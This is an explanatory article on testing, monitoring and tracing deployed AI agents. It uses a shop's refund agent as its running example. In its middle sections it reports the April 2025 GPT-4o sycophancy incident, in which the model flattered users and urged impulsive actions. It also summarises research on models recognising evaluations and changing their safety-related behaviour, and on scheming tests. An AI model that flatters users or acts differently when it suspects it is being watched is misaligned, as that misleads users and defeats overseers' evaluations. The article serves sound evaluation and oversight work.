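# Continuous evaluation and observability of deployed AI systems, and their overlap with software quality engineering

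## Testing, monitoring and observability: the basic ideas

Continuous evaluation means repeatedly testing an AI system after its release, both on stored test cases and on the work it does for real users. Observability is how well engineers can work out what happened inside a running system, and why, from the data it emits. Teams that run products built on language models need both, because these products can go wrong without crashing and can fail at a task they did well the day before. Most of the methods come from software engineering, where teams have tested and monitored live services for decades, but a fair number of them rely on assumptions that don't hold for language models.

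### A refund agent

An online shop might use an agent for customer support. "Agent" here means an AI system that works through a task in several steps, calling tools and acting on the results. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund, the agent reads the shop's refund policy, looks up the order, checks it against the policy, issues the refund and writes a reply. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run such systems, uses a similar refund service as its worked example, with the job split among several agents.

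The model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The prompt is the standing instruction it receives with every request ("You handle refunds for..."). The harness is an ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs the tools and manages the memory of the conversation. The tools are the order lookup and the refund call, and the data are the policy document and the order records. Serving software runs the model on its hardware, with settings such as how much randomness goes into choosing each word. The deployed AI system is all of these parts together, in use by real customers. Different teams or companies may own the parts. A change to any of them, from a new model to an edited sentence in the refund policy, alters the system and can affect what customers get.

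Some agent failures produce explicit errors. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the agent that checks the policy returns a field called "reason" where the refund tool expects a "refund reason code", and the tool rejects the call with an error that any competent monitoring catches. In their other example, which is harder to detect, an expense-claims agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every step reports success. Conventional services can fail this way too. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) opens a chapter with a major outage in which no single component fails. For an agent, though, a clean technical record is especially weak evidence that the customer got the right answer.

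### What software teams already do

A unit test runs one small piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected value. The refund harness might contain a function that counts the days since delivery. A unit test gives it 1 March and 20 March and checks that it returns 19. An end-to-end test uses the whole system as a customer would, submitting a refund request to a test copy of the shop and checking that the money arrives.

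A regression is a loss of quality caused by a change. When engineers fix a bug, they usually write a regression test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new, and keep it so that they will notice if the bug returns. Under continuous integration, developers merge their changes into a shared codebase often, and a server rebuilds the program and reruns the tests each time. A test acts as a release gate if its failure blocks the release.

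Tests miss some problems because the test environment never quite matches the live one. So teams first send a small share of traffic to a new version, which is called a canary release, and compare it with the rest of the service, the control. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it gets 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail (0.20 × 0.05), compared with 20% if it were released everywhere at once. A 1% failure rate is easy to overlook on a chart of the whole service, so the team has to plot the two versions separately.

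If the canary seems faulty, the team rolls back the release, restoring the previous version. Google reports that changes to programs or configuration trigger most of its incidents, so undoing the latest change is a good first step even before anyone understands the fault. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a well-tested release that took down a critical service. The outage lasted only four minutes because the engineer rolled the release back immediately.

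Teams define how much failure is tolerable with a service level objective, a numerical target for how often a service must behave acceptably over a period. One example in Google's *Service Level Objectives* is that 99% of a certain kind of call should complete in under 100 milliseconds. The remaining 1% is the error budget, so a service handling a million such calls a day can have 10,000 slow ones and still meet the objective. Teams use the amount of budget left to help decide when the next release goes out.

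Google lists correctness as a concern for all systems, but says that meeting it is usually not the reliability engineers' job because it tends to depend on the data rather than the infrastructure. That division of labour is reasonable for a storage system, but less so for the refund agent, because people mainly want to know whether its answer was right.

After a serious incident, the team writes a postmortem, an account of what happened, what caused it, and what changes should prevent a repeat. Google wants postmortems to be blameless, meaning that the writers assume everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, because people who expect punishment hide problems. Google also requires a postmortem when monitoring fails, which usually means that a person found the problem before an alarm went off.

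### Who decides what is correct

Every test needs a way to tell right output from wrong, which testers call the test oracle. In the date-counting test, the oracle is a check that the result equals 19. This check works only if the function always returns the same result for the same input and somebody can write down the right result beforehand.

The first assumption fails because serving software commonly picks each word partly at random. The same complaint, sent twice, may get two different replies and occasionally two different decisions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warn that behaviour under identical conditions may differ "subtly or even vastly". One pass therefore proves little, since an agent that fails a case 10% of the time will still pass a single test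 90% of the time. It will pass three independent runs in a row 73% of the time.

The second assumption fails because a correct reply can be worded in many ways. Suppose the expected reply is "Your refund of £39 is on its way." The reply "I've sent £39 back to your card" is just as good but shares few words with it. The reply "Your refund of £93 is on its way" swaps two digits and is wrong. A test that requires an exact match rejects both replies, and one that measures word overlap scores the wrong reply higher.

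Some conventional software also lacks a single right output, as with the ranking of search results. Parts of the agent's work still have an exact oracle. For example, a test can compare the amount transferred in the payment records with a fixed figure. For the rest, such as whether the reply explained the decision fairly, the team needs a grader, meaning a program, a person or another language model that scores the output. Graders make mistakes that an exact comparison does not.

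### Evaluation, monitoring and observability

People use "evaluation", "monitoring" and "observability" loosely, and often interchangeably. Evaluation is a repeatable procedure for scoring the quality of a system's work, either offline, on stored test cases, or online, on outputs produced for real users. Monitoring checks whether a signal that someone chose in advance has crossed a limit. Observability helps people explain behaviour that nobody foresaw. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, makes the same distinction between monitoring, which relies on predefined sets of measurements, and observability, which relies on exploring patterns that nobody defined beforehand.

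Monitoring and observability both depend on telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. Telemetry is mostly metrics (numbers measured over time), logs (time-stamped entries) and traces. A trace is the linked record of everything done to serve one request. Each timed operation in a trace, such as a model call or tool call, is a span.

Suppose the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 and uploads the new policy, but the old document stays in the store that the agent searches. Some runs retrieve the old text. The dashboards show no problem, since the refund calls succeed and replies go out in seconds. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* calls this an implicit error, a response with a success code but the wrong content, and warns that only end-to-end tests can detect it.

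An evaluation can find a failure that nobody foresaw. For example, a reviewer scores 200 recent conversations against the new refund policy and finds 12 refunds outside the window. The team now knows that about 6% of its conversations end in a wrong refund, but not why. An engineer compares the 12 runs with the good ones on everything the telemetry holds: the customer's language, the time of day, the model version and the document retrieved. The engineer finds that all 12 used the old policy. Observability is the ability to trace a failure to its cause in this way, and here it depends on the harness already recording which document each run retrieved. The team can then monitor for this failure by adding an alert for any run that retrieves a superseded document.

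Not everyone uses the terms this way. Rao and colleagues count any measurement of a system after deployment, including evaluation, as monitoring, and Google expects monitoring to address both what is broken and why. The narrower meanings are worth keeping because a team can easily have one of the three without the others. The shop, for example, had good monitoring throughout but was still giving money away.

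### Where the word "observability" comes from

The term "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and chemical reactors. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied how to reconstruct the parts of a system that can't be measured from those that can. He defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers needed to predict its future behaviour, and its outputs as the quantities that can be measured directly. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its outputs over time.

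The state of a car moving along a straight road at constant speed consists of two numbers, its position *p* and its speed *v* per second. An instrument that measures position reads *p* and, one second later, *p* + *v*. The difference between the readings is the speed, so two readings recover the whole state. A speedometer reads *v* every time. Two cars a hundred miles apart but travelling at the same speed produce identical speedometer readings, so the system is not observable with a speedometer alone.

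Linear systems have a general test for observability. The state *x* holds *n* numbers and changes as *x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ, and the measurement is *y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking *C*, *CA*, and so on to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*, meaning it has *n* independent rows. Measuring the car's position gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, so the system is observable. Measuring only its speed gives (0, 1) twice, so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable.

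Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that a record of a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable, where controllable means that the inputs can influence it. In some cases, the record is not enough to determine whether the system is stable.

Software engineers borrowed the word "observability" when they began splitting large programs into many services. Twitter (2013) described its move from one large program to hundreds of services, after which nobody could find a fault by stepping through a single piece of code. Its Observability team ran systems that collected about 170 million metrics every minute. Charity Majors, a co-founder of the tool vendor Honeycomb, thinks Twitter was only using the word as a synonym for telemetry. In Honeycomb's *Observability* (2021), she sets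 a stricter standard, that engineers should be able to understand any state of the system, however strange, without shipping new code. The refund case shows why that last condition matters. If the harness had not recorded the retrieved document, the team would have had to add the recording, release it and wait for more customers to get wrong refunds.

The definition still varies by vendor. In 2017 the engineer Peter Bourgon described metrics, logs and traces as the three pillars of observability, and companies that sold tools for any of the three adopted the phrase. Majors calls it nonsense, but she also has a product to sell, and her own list of technical requirements includes a particular style of database. In *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026) still complain about hype and marketing budgets, and argue that observability is a property of dependable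 software, whereas DORA defines it as tooling. Treating it as a property is closer to Kalman's definition, but his test gives a yes or a no because he has the system's equations. Nobody has usable equations for a refund agent, so its observability is a matter of degree.

### From DevOps to a working loop

Software teams began treating release and operation as one continuous job before language models existed. According to Rao and colleagues, teams were converging by 2008 on DevOps, which joins the people who write software with those who run it and automates the testing in between. MLOps extended this approach to machine learning, where teams also have to look after training data and retrained models, and watch for drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outputs or the relation between them. The latest labels are LLMOps, for applications built on language models, and AgentOps, for agents.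 Diagnosing faults is also different for agents. According to Wang and colleagues, a conventional operator looks for a faulty server or service in a map of dependencies, while an agent's operator looks for a faulty action in the record of a run.

The work forms a loop: record, score, detect, diagnose, change, test, release. In the refund case, the harness records each run, a grader scores a sample, the team notices that wrong refunds have risen, and an engineer traces them to the old policy document, which is then deleted. The team adds the 12 failed conversations to the stored test cases, runs the new version against all of them, and starts releasing it to customers through a canary release, while the harness keeps recording. Google manages its service level objectives with a shorter loop (measure, compare with the target, decide, act). With an agent, more of the work goes into scoring and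 diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure what some of these steps contribute. They built 32 small tasks in areas such as order processing and incident recovery, and ran each three times. They planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs, for instance by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. A run passed only if it ended in the correct state and the agent did nothing unsafe.

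| Help given to the agent | Correct final state | Passed overall | Average tool steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% | 8.00 |
| Repair after a failed run | 99.0% | 50.0% | 16.11 |
| Also interrupted when an anomaly appears | 97.9% | 85.4% | 12.48 |
| Also given the step that caused the fault | 100.0% | 87.5% | 11.24 |

Repair at the end of a run fixed nearly every final state, but half the runs still failed because a repair cannot erase a wrong action the agent has already taken, such as changing the wrong order. Catching the fault during the run made a large difference. Pointing to the faulty step shortened the work but rescued only two more runs, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.50). The test conditions were favorable, since the faults were planted and the detector caught all 72 with no false alarms, which few live services could achieve. Even so, some runs failed because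 the agent did something irreversible before the next check.

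## Why a passed release test does not settle how a system behaves in use

Suppose the refund agent passes all 200 of its stored test cases on Monday and goes live on Tuesday. This result is a good guide to how it will treat customers only if five conditions hold. Customers' messages must resemble the test cases, and the system must stay as it was on Monday. One run of each case must be typical of the thousands that follow, and the tests must score every quality that matters. The agent must also behave the same way in a test as it does with a customer. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, though the evidence is stronger for some failures than for others.

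### Live inputs differ from test inputs

Rao and colleagues point out that controlled tests can't account for the variety of real-world use. For example, a tester might request a refund by writing "My kettle arrived cracked and I would like a refund," while a customer might write "kettle broken AGAIN, want my money" and mention three messages later that the order was a gift.

Wording alone can greatly change a model's accuracy. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), rewording each problem without changing what it asked. On average, accuracy on the same problems differed by 74.7 percentage points between the best and worst wordings, and models lost correct answers to rewording more often than they gained them. A live system should not be expected to lose that much, because the figure compares the two extremes. The losses were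 concentrated in particular kinds of rewording, so a test set that leaves out one of those kinds will make the system look better than it is.

Test writers also tend to help the model without meaning to. Using *GardenBench*, a set of about a hundred everyday tasks designed for cheap and frequent testing, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose significantly when the prompt specified an exact answer format or a list of options, neither of which customers provide.

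### The system changes after the test

The shop's outdated policy document was one example of a system changing while the model stayed the same. The model itself can be harder to keep track of, because most teams rent it. They send text to an endpoint, an address on a provider's servers, and get text back. They can't see the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. They also can't see the software, hardware or hidden instructions around those weights. The provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

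The best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The most striking result in the first version of the paper was that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

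The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither version was checking for divisors.

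Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what constant guessing would produce. The June version also no longer reasoned step by step when told to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March score may not reflect real ability either, because Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that spotted only those and called everything else prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such easy cases from their own set, so their objection still largely applies to the revised test.

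An automatic judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's programs in March and only 10% in June, because the June version added formatting marks that stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, the judge accepted 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June ones. GPT-4's code had improved, but any product that ran its output directly would have broken. An agent that used GPT-4 to answer questions by searching Wikipedia matched the reference answer 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June, partly because its harness could not parse the format of the March replies.

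Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the underlying ability is intact. The distinction mostly affects how the shop fixes the problem. A few lines of code in the harness can strip out formatting marks, but a loss of ability may require a different model.

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI had never presented as identical. A team can postpone a change of version by requesting a dated one, but providers eventually retire old versions, and the replacement may be worse at some things. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed several families of openly released chat models through 40 steps from one generation to the next. Scores on trustworthiness tests changed by 8 percentage points on average, and nearly half of the changes were declines.

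Even a dated version of a model may change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by ten providers, for more than four months in all. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the possible first tokens (words or word fragments) of its reply. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the averages on consecutive days differed by far more than usual for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per monitored endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all were on models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Of the four providers the researchers asked about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though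 one of those said it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by a second team with some of the same members, shows how to detect changes from the output alone. The team searched for prompts on which two possible first words had almost exactly the same probability, since even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. Over 23 days they detected lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. The public changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirms one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion.

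Neither set of endpoints was a random sample. The first included only those that report probabilities, and the second favoured cheap ones. The methods also detect any change, including harmless ones, so they don't show how often a customer would have noticed. Some changes clearly did reach users. In three incidents in 2025, altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok, and faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded replies from its Claude models for weeks.

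In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its performance. The study covered only one model and one problem, but it suggests that a test result can depend on the hour the team ran the test.

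### One pass is a small sample

An agent that makes a wrong payment in one conversation out of every thousand has an 82% chance of getting through 200 test cases without a mistake (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). If it handles 10,000 conversations a day in use, it will make about ten wrong payments daily. Running each test case several times helps measure common failures, but measuring one this rare would take thousands of runs.

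Turning down a model's randomness doesn't remove the variation in its answers. Chen and colleagues used a low-randomness setting and gave the same opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

Agents take many steps, so their runs have more chances to diverge. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on eight runs in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, only about 2% would pass all eight runs (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017). The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, and a tester can't tell which are which from a single pass.

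This variation also makes it harder to tell whether a hosted model has changed. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran their benchmark on 16 models in the second half of August 2026, testing most of them every day. Scores moved from day to day without a steady trend, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which averaged 73% and 72%, swapped places more than once. The researchers suggest that models may be both improving and degrading after release, but each model attempted each task only once a day, and chance alone could reorder two models a point apart. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since release. The timing suggests that the dip may reflect this change, but a single small dip is weak evidence.

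### The tests omit a quality that matters

A team can test realistic inputs many times on a system that never changes and still fail to measure what goes wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case in unusual detail. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

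The problem began in training, where OpenAI has a model write replies, rates them with several reward signals (such as correctness, helpfulness and safety), and adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated kind. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to how memory was handled. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

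The new version then went through OpenAI's usual review.

| Review stage | What it covered | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
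| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

No stage of the release process included an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the process. The expert testers had no specific instruction to look for it, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI later described its decision to trust good numbers over a few people's impressions as "the wrong call".

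The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI edited the model's prompt to reduce it. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

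The main failure was the missing evaluation, but the tests also no longer matched how people used the product. OpenAI says that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. A flattering answer can do more harm there than in response to a question about code. Sunday's repair also shows how much a provider can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Nothing in the account suggests that random variation played a part, or that the model had detected that it was being tested.

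The A/B test failed even though it used real people, partly because it was not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval and then counted their approval as evidence that the model was good. Live data would not have helped much without a better measure of quality.

OpenAI promised that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, would now be able to block a launch even when the metrics look good. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

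The software developer Simon Willison (2025) likened the account to a good outage postmortem and thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so it's hard to know how many good releases a stricter rule would have delayed. A milder rule would be to treat such doubts as a reason to write a new evaluation before deciding.

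### Models can sometimes recognise a test

The last condition is that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Conventional software can also violate this condition if someone programs it to detect a test, but a language model may detect the difference without anyone intending it to.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked where each had come from. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Needham and colleagues (2025), whose study Li and colleagues built on, had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of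 agents at work.

These scores partly reflect how the researchers assembled the transcripts. Every model tended to rate conversations written by one of Anthropic's models as more like real use, whoever the user was. Such differences accounted for about 11% of the variance in ratings of real transcripts. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

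A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise, but there is some evidence that models represent the difference between tests and real use without being asked. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues distinguished test prompts from real ones by applying a simple classifier to a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on six models with published weights, in which the classifier scored above 0.7 on every model.

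Some models' written reasoning also refers to being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found such references in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming, and that Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% while training Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters for release testing if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments, also described by Li and colleagues, in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed the model's safety-related behaviour. Most of this work concerns safety evaluations, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to routine product tests, such as whether an agent applies a refund window correctly.

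Developers can use live traffic to check how realistic their tests are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's safety evaluations with real use by how often the Beam model states that it is in a test. The rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. A much higher rate in the evaluations would have suggested that the evaluations were contrived. The report warns that a low rate doesn't prove the model is unaware, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

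### What continuous evaluation cannot replace

Live checks detect a fault only after users have encountered it. OpenAI responded quickly to the GPT-4o problem, within about three days of starting the release, but it could not take back advice that people had already followed.

A team can roughly estimate the damage by multiplying the conversations per day, the share that go wrong and the days until the repair. With 10,000 conversations a day, a 6% error rate and three days until the repair, the shop would issue 1,800 wrong refunds, which it could probably absorb. The same number of wrongly deleted accounts would be unacceptable, as would 1,800 wrong doses at a pharmacy. Where the harm is irreversible, the team needs a release gate and may also need to require a person's approval for certain actions by the agent.

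Similarly, OpenAI tests before launch for severe risks that it can name in advance, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It expects to learn about subtler problems, such as changes in tone, partly from real use.

Another advantage of release tests is that the team controls the cases. It can run the old and new versions on identical cases with known answers. It can also include situations that are rare in live traffic but serious, such as a customer who mentions suicide or an attacker who tries to empty the refund account. Waiting for enough of these to occur naturally would be slow and dangerous.

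Another objection to repeated testing is its cost. A full run of GardenBench costs about $50, or roughly $18,000 a year if a team repeats it daily. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues contrast this with a large set of agent benchmarks that cost $40,000 to run once on nine models, and cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models is growing 3- to 18-fold a year. Chauvin and colleagues describe a project that tested five hosted models four times a day but shut down after 40 days because of its cost, which was only $5 a day.

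Their own hourly check with the letter "x" would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1. It can detect that the model has changed but not whether the change matters, so they suggest using it as an alarm that triggers a fuller investigation. This makes good sense for a hosted model, but it would not have caught the shop's old policy document, because the model there had not changed.

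Continuous evaluation also puts users' privacy at risk. To score a live conversation, the team has to keep it and let a person or another model read it. Customers of a refund agent may reveal their addresses and bank details, and users of a general chatbot may reveal far more. The team can reduce the exposure by scoring a small sample and deleting personal details, though a deleted detail is sometimes the one that would have explained the failure. Invented test cases avoid the problem because they contain no real user's data.

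Better release tests can close part of the gap. The shop can build test cases from the way customers really write, run each one many times, and add an evaluation whenever it discovers a quality it had overlooked. But a test run on Monday can't detect a change the model's provider makes on Wednesday, and nobody writes a test for a problem they haven't thought of. Live checks can detect the provider's change if they measure something it affects, and they give people a chance to notice unforeseen problems. Only the release gate can stop a fault before it reaches a customer, so the shop should test there for every failure it can foresee but couldn't undo.

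## Recording what an AI system did

Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays a customer on Wednesday and an engineer investigates on Friday. By then the agent may have a new prompt, and resending the same message may produce a different decision. The engineer can find out what happened only if the system recorded it at the time, usually as a trace.

### How a trace is built

When the customer's message arrives, the harness creates a trace identifier, a random number long enough that two requests will almost never share one. It then opens a span for the whole job, with its own identifier and a start time. For each smaller operation, such as a model call, it opens another span with the same trace identifier and stores the first span's identifier as the parent. When each operation ends, the harness adds an end time and a status to the span and sends it to a central store.

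The order lookup runs on a different service, so the request has to carry the trace identifiers. Under W3C Trace Context, a widely used web standard, the harness adds a header containing the trace identifier, the identifier of the current span and a flag showing whether it is keeping this trace. The order service puts the same trace identifier on its own spans and makes the caller's span their parent. The store can then rebuild the tree by matching identifiers. If a service ignores the header, its spans end up in a separate trace and the original has a gap.

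Log entries can also carry the trace identifier. In the refund example from Wang and colleagues, the policy agent misnames a field and logs a warning about its output. A third of a second later, the tool agent logs the resulting error. An engineer who searches for the trace identifier sees both entries together, without the thousands from other refunds.

The kettle refund might produce the following trace (the figures are invented).

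| Span | Parent | Operation | Model | Tool or service | Tokens in / out | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent` | | | 5,000 / 140 | 5.3 s | Success |
| 2 | 1 | `retrieval` | | Policy store | | 0.2 s | Success |
| 3 | 1 | `chat` | Model A | | 1,500 / 30 | 1.1 s | Success |
| 4 | 1 | `execute_tool` | | Order lookup | | 0.3 s | Success |
| 5 | 4 | Network request | | Order service | | 0.2 s | Success |
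| 6 | 1 | `chat` | Model A | | 1,700 / 40 | 1.3 s | Success |
| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool` | | Issue refund | | 0.7 s | Success |
| 8 | 7 | Network request | | Payment service | | 0.6 s | Success |
| 9 | 1 | `chat` | Model A | | 1,800 / 70 | 1.6 s | Success |

The harness fetches the policy, and the model outputs a request for the order (span 3), a refund decision (span 6) and the reply (span 9). Model calls take 4.0 of the 5.3 seconds. The harness resends the whole conversation with every model call, so the input grows and the shop pays for 5,000 input tokens, although the conversation contains fewer than 2,000 tokens of distinct text.

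The refund would be wrong if the kettle had arrived 19 days before the customer complained and the search in span 2 had returned the old 30-day policy instead of the current 14-day one. Each "success" in the table would still be accurate, because the search did return a document and the payment service did pay £39. A correct refund for a kettle delivered last week would produce the same nine rows with slightly different numbers.

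Some wrong runs are easier to spot from the structure of the trace. Wang and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first, then fails to find a new slot. Every tool call may report success, but a simple rule about the order of spans would catch the cancellation coming before any confirmation. A rule of this kind would not catch the kettle refund, because the agent took the right steps in the right order but used the wrong document.

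### What AI systems add to a trace

In a conventional service, programmers decide in advance most of what one component sends to another, so an engineer can often work out the contents of a request from the code. In an AI agent, the model generates much of this content anew in each run, so the trace has to record the inputs and outputs of each step, along with the settings and versions that produced them.

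Most tracing tools now build on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats and libraries for telemetry. Its semantic conventions standardize the names of the fields in a span so that tools from different companies can read the same data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrieval and tools, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. Both list some fields that software should fill in by default, where the information is available, and others that a team has to switch on.

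| Information | Field in the conventions | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation identifier | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Yes |
| Model requested, and model that replied | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes |
| Agent version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | Yes |
| Sampling settings | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.top_p`, `gen_ai.request.seed` | Yes |
| Token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Yes |
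| Messages to and from the model | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| Standing prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Tool arguments and results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | No |

The conversation identifier links separate traces. If the customer mentions on Tuesday that the kettle was a gift and asks for a refund on Wednesday, those messages may be in two traces, and a reader would need the first to understand the second. Among the sampling settings, temperature controls randomness, top-p restricts the model to the more probable words, and a seed makes a repeated request more likely, though not certain, to give the same result.

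The default fields would not have shown the shop's engineer any difference between the 12 wrong refunds and the good ones, because they include the name of the data source the agent searched but not the document it found. Turning on recording of retrieved documents adds at least an identifier and a relevance score for each, but this helps only if the old and new policies have different identifiers. If the shop stores every edition under the name "refund-policy", it also needs to record an edition number or a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does.

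The fields for a model call don't include a version number for the prompt, so a team has to add its own or give the agent a new version whenever someone edits the prompt. Recording the name of the model that replied is useful when a provider redirects requests, but the team has only the provider's word for that name. Chauvin and colleagues found suspected model changes where the name stayed the same, so a version field would not have shown them.

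Wang and colleagues also recommend saving checkpoints of the agent's memory and environment so that the team can restart a failed run from an earlier step. If a team hosts an open model itself, they suggest collecting internal data too, such as the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Teams that rent access to a model usually can't get most of this internal data.

### Agents, tools and evaluation results

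The OpenTelemetry conventions name each kind of operation. `create_agent` records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service that stores it for later use. `invoke_agent` records one use of the agent and is normally the parent of the other spans in the run. `execute_tool` records one tool call. The shop's own code usually runs the tools, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add these spans by hand when automatic recording doesn't cover them.

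What a team can record depends on where it collects telemetry. Many companies send all their model calls through a gateway, a shared service that handles access and billing. Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway can't record planning, retrieval or tool work that happens inside the application. For the kettle refund, a gateway would have recorded the three model calls but not the policy search.

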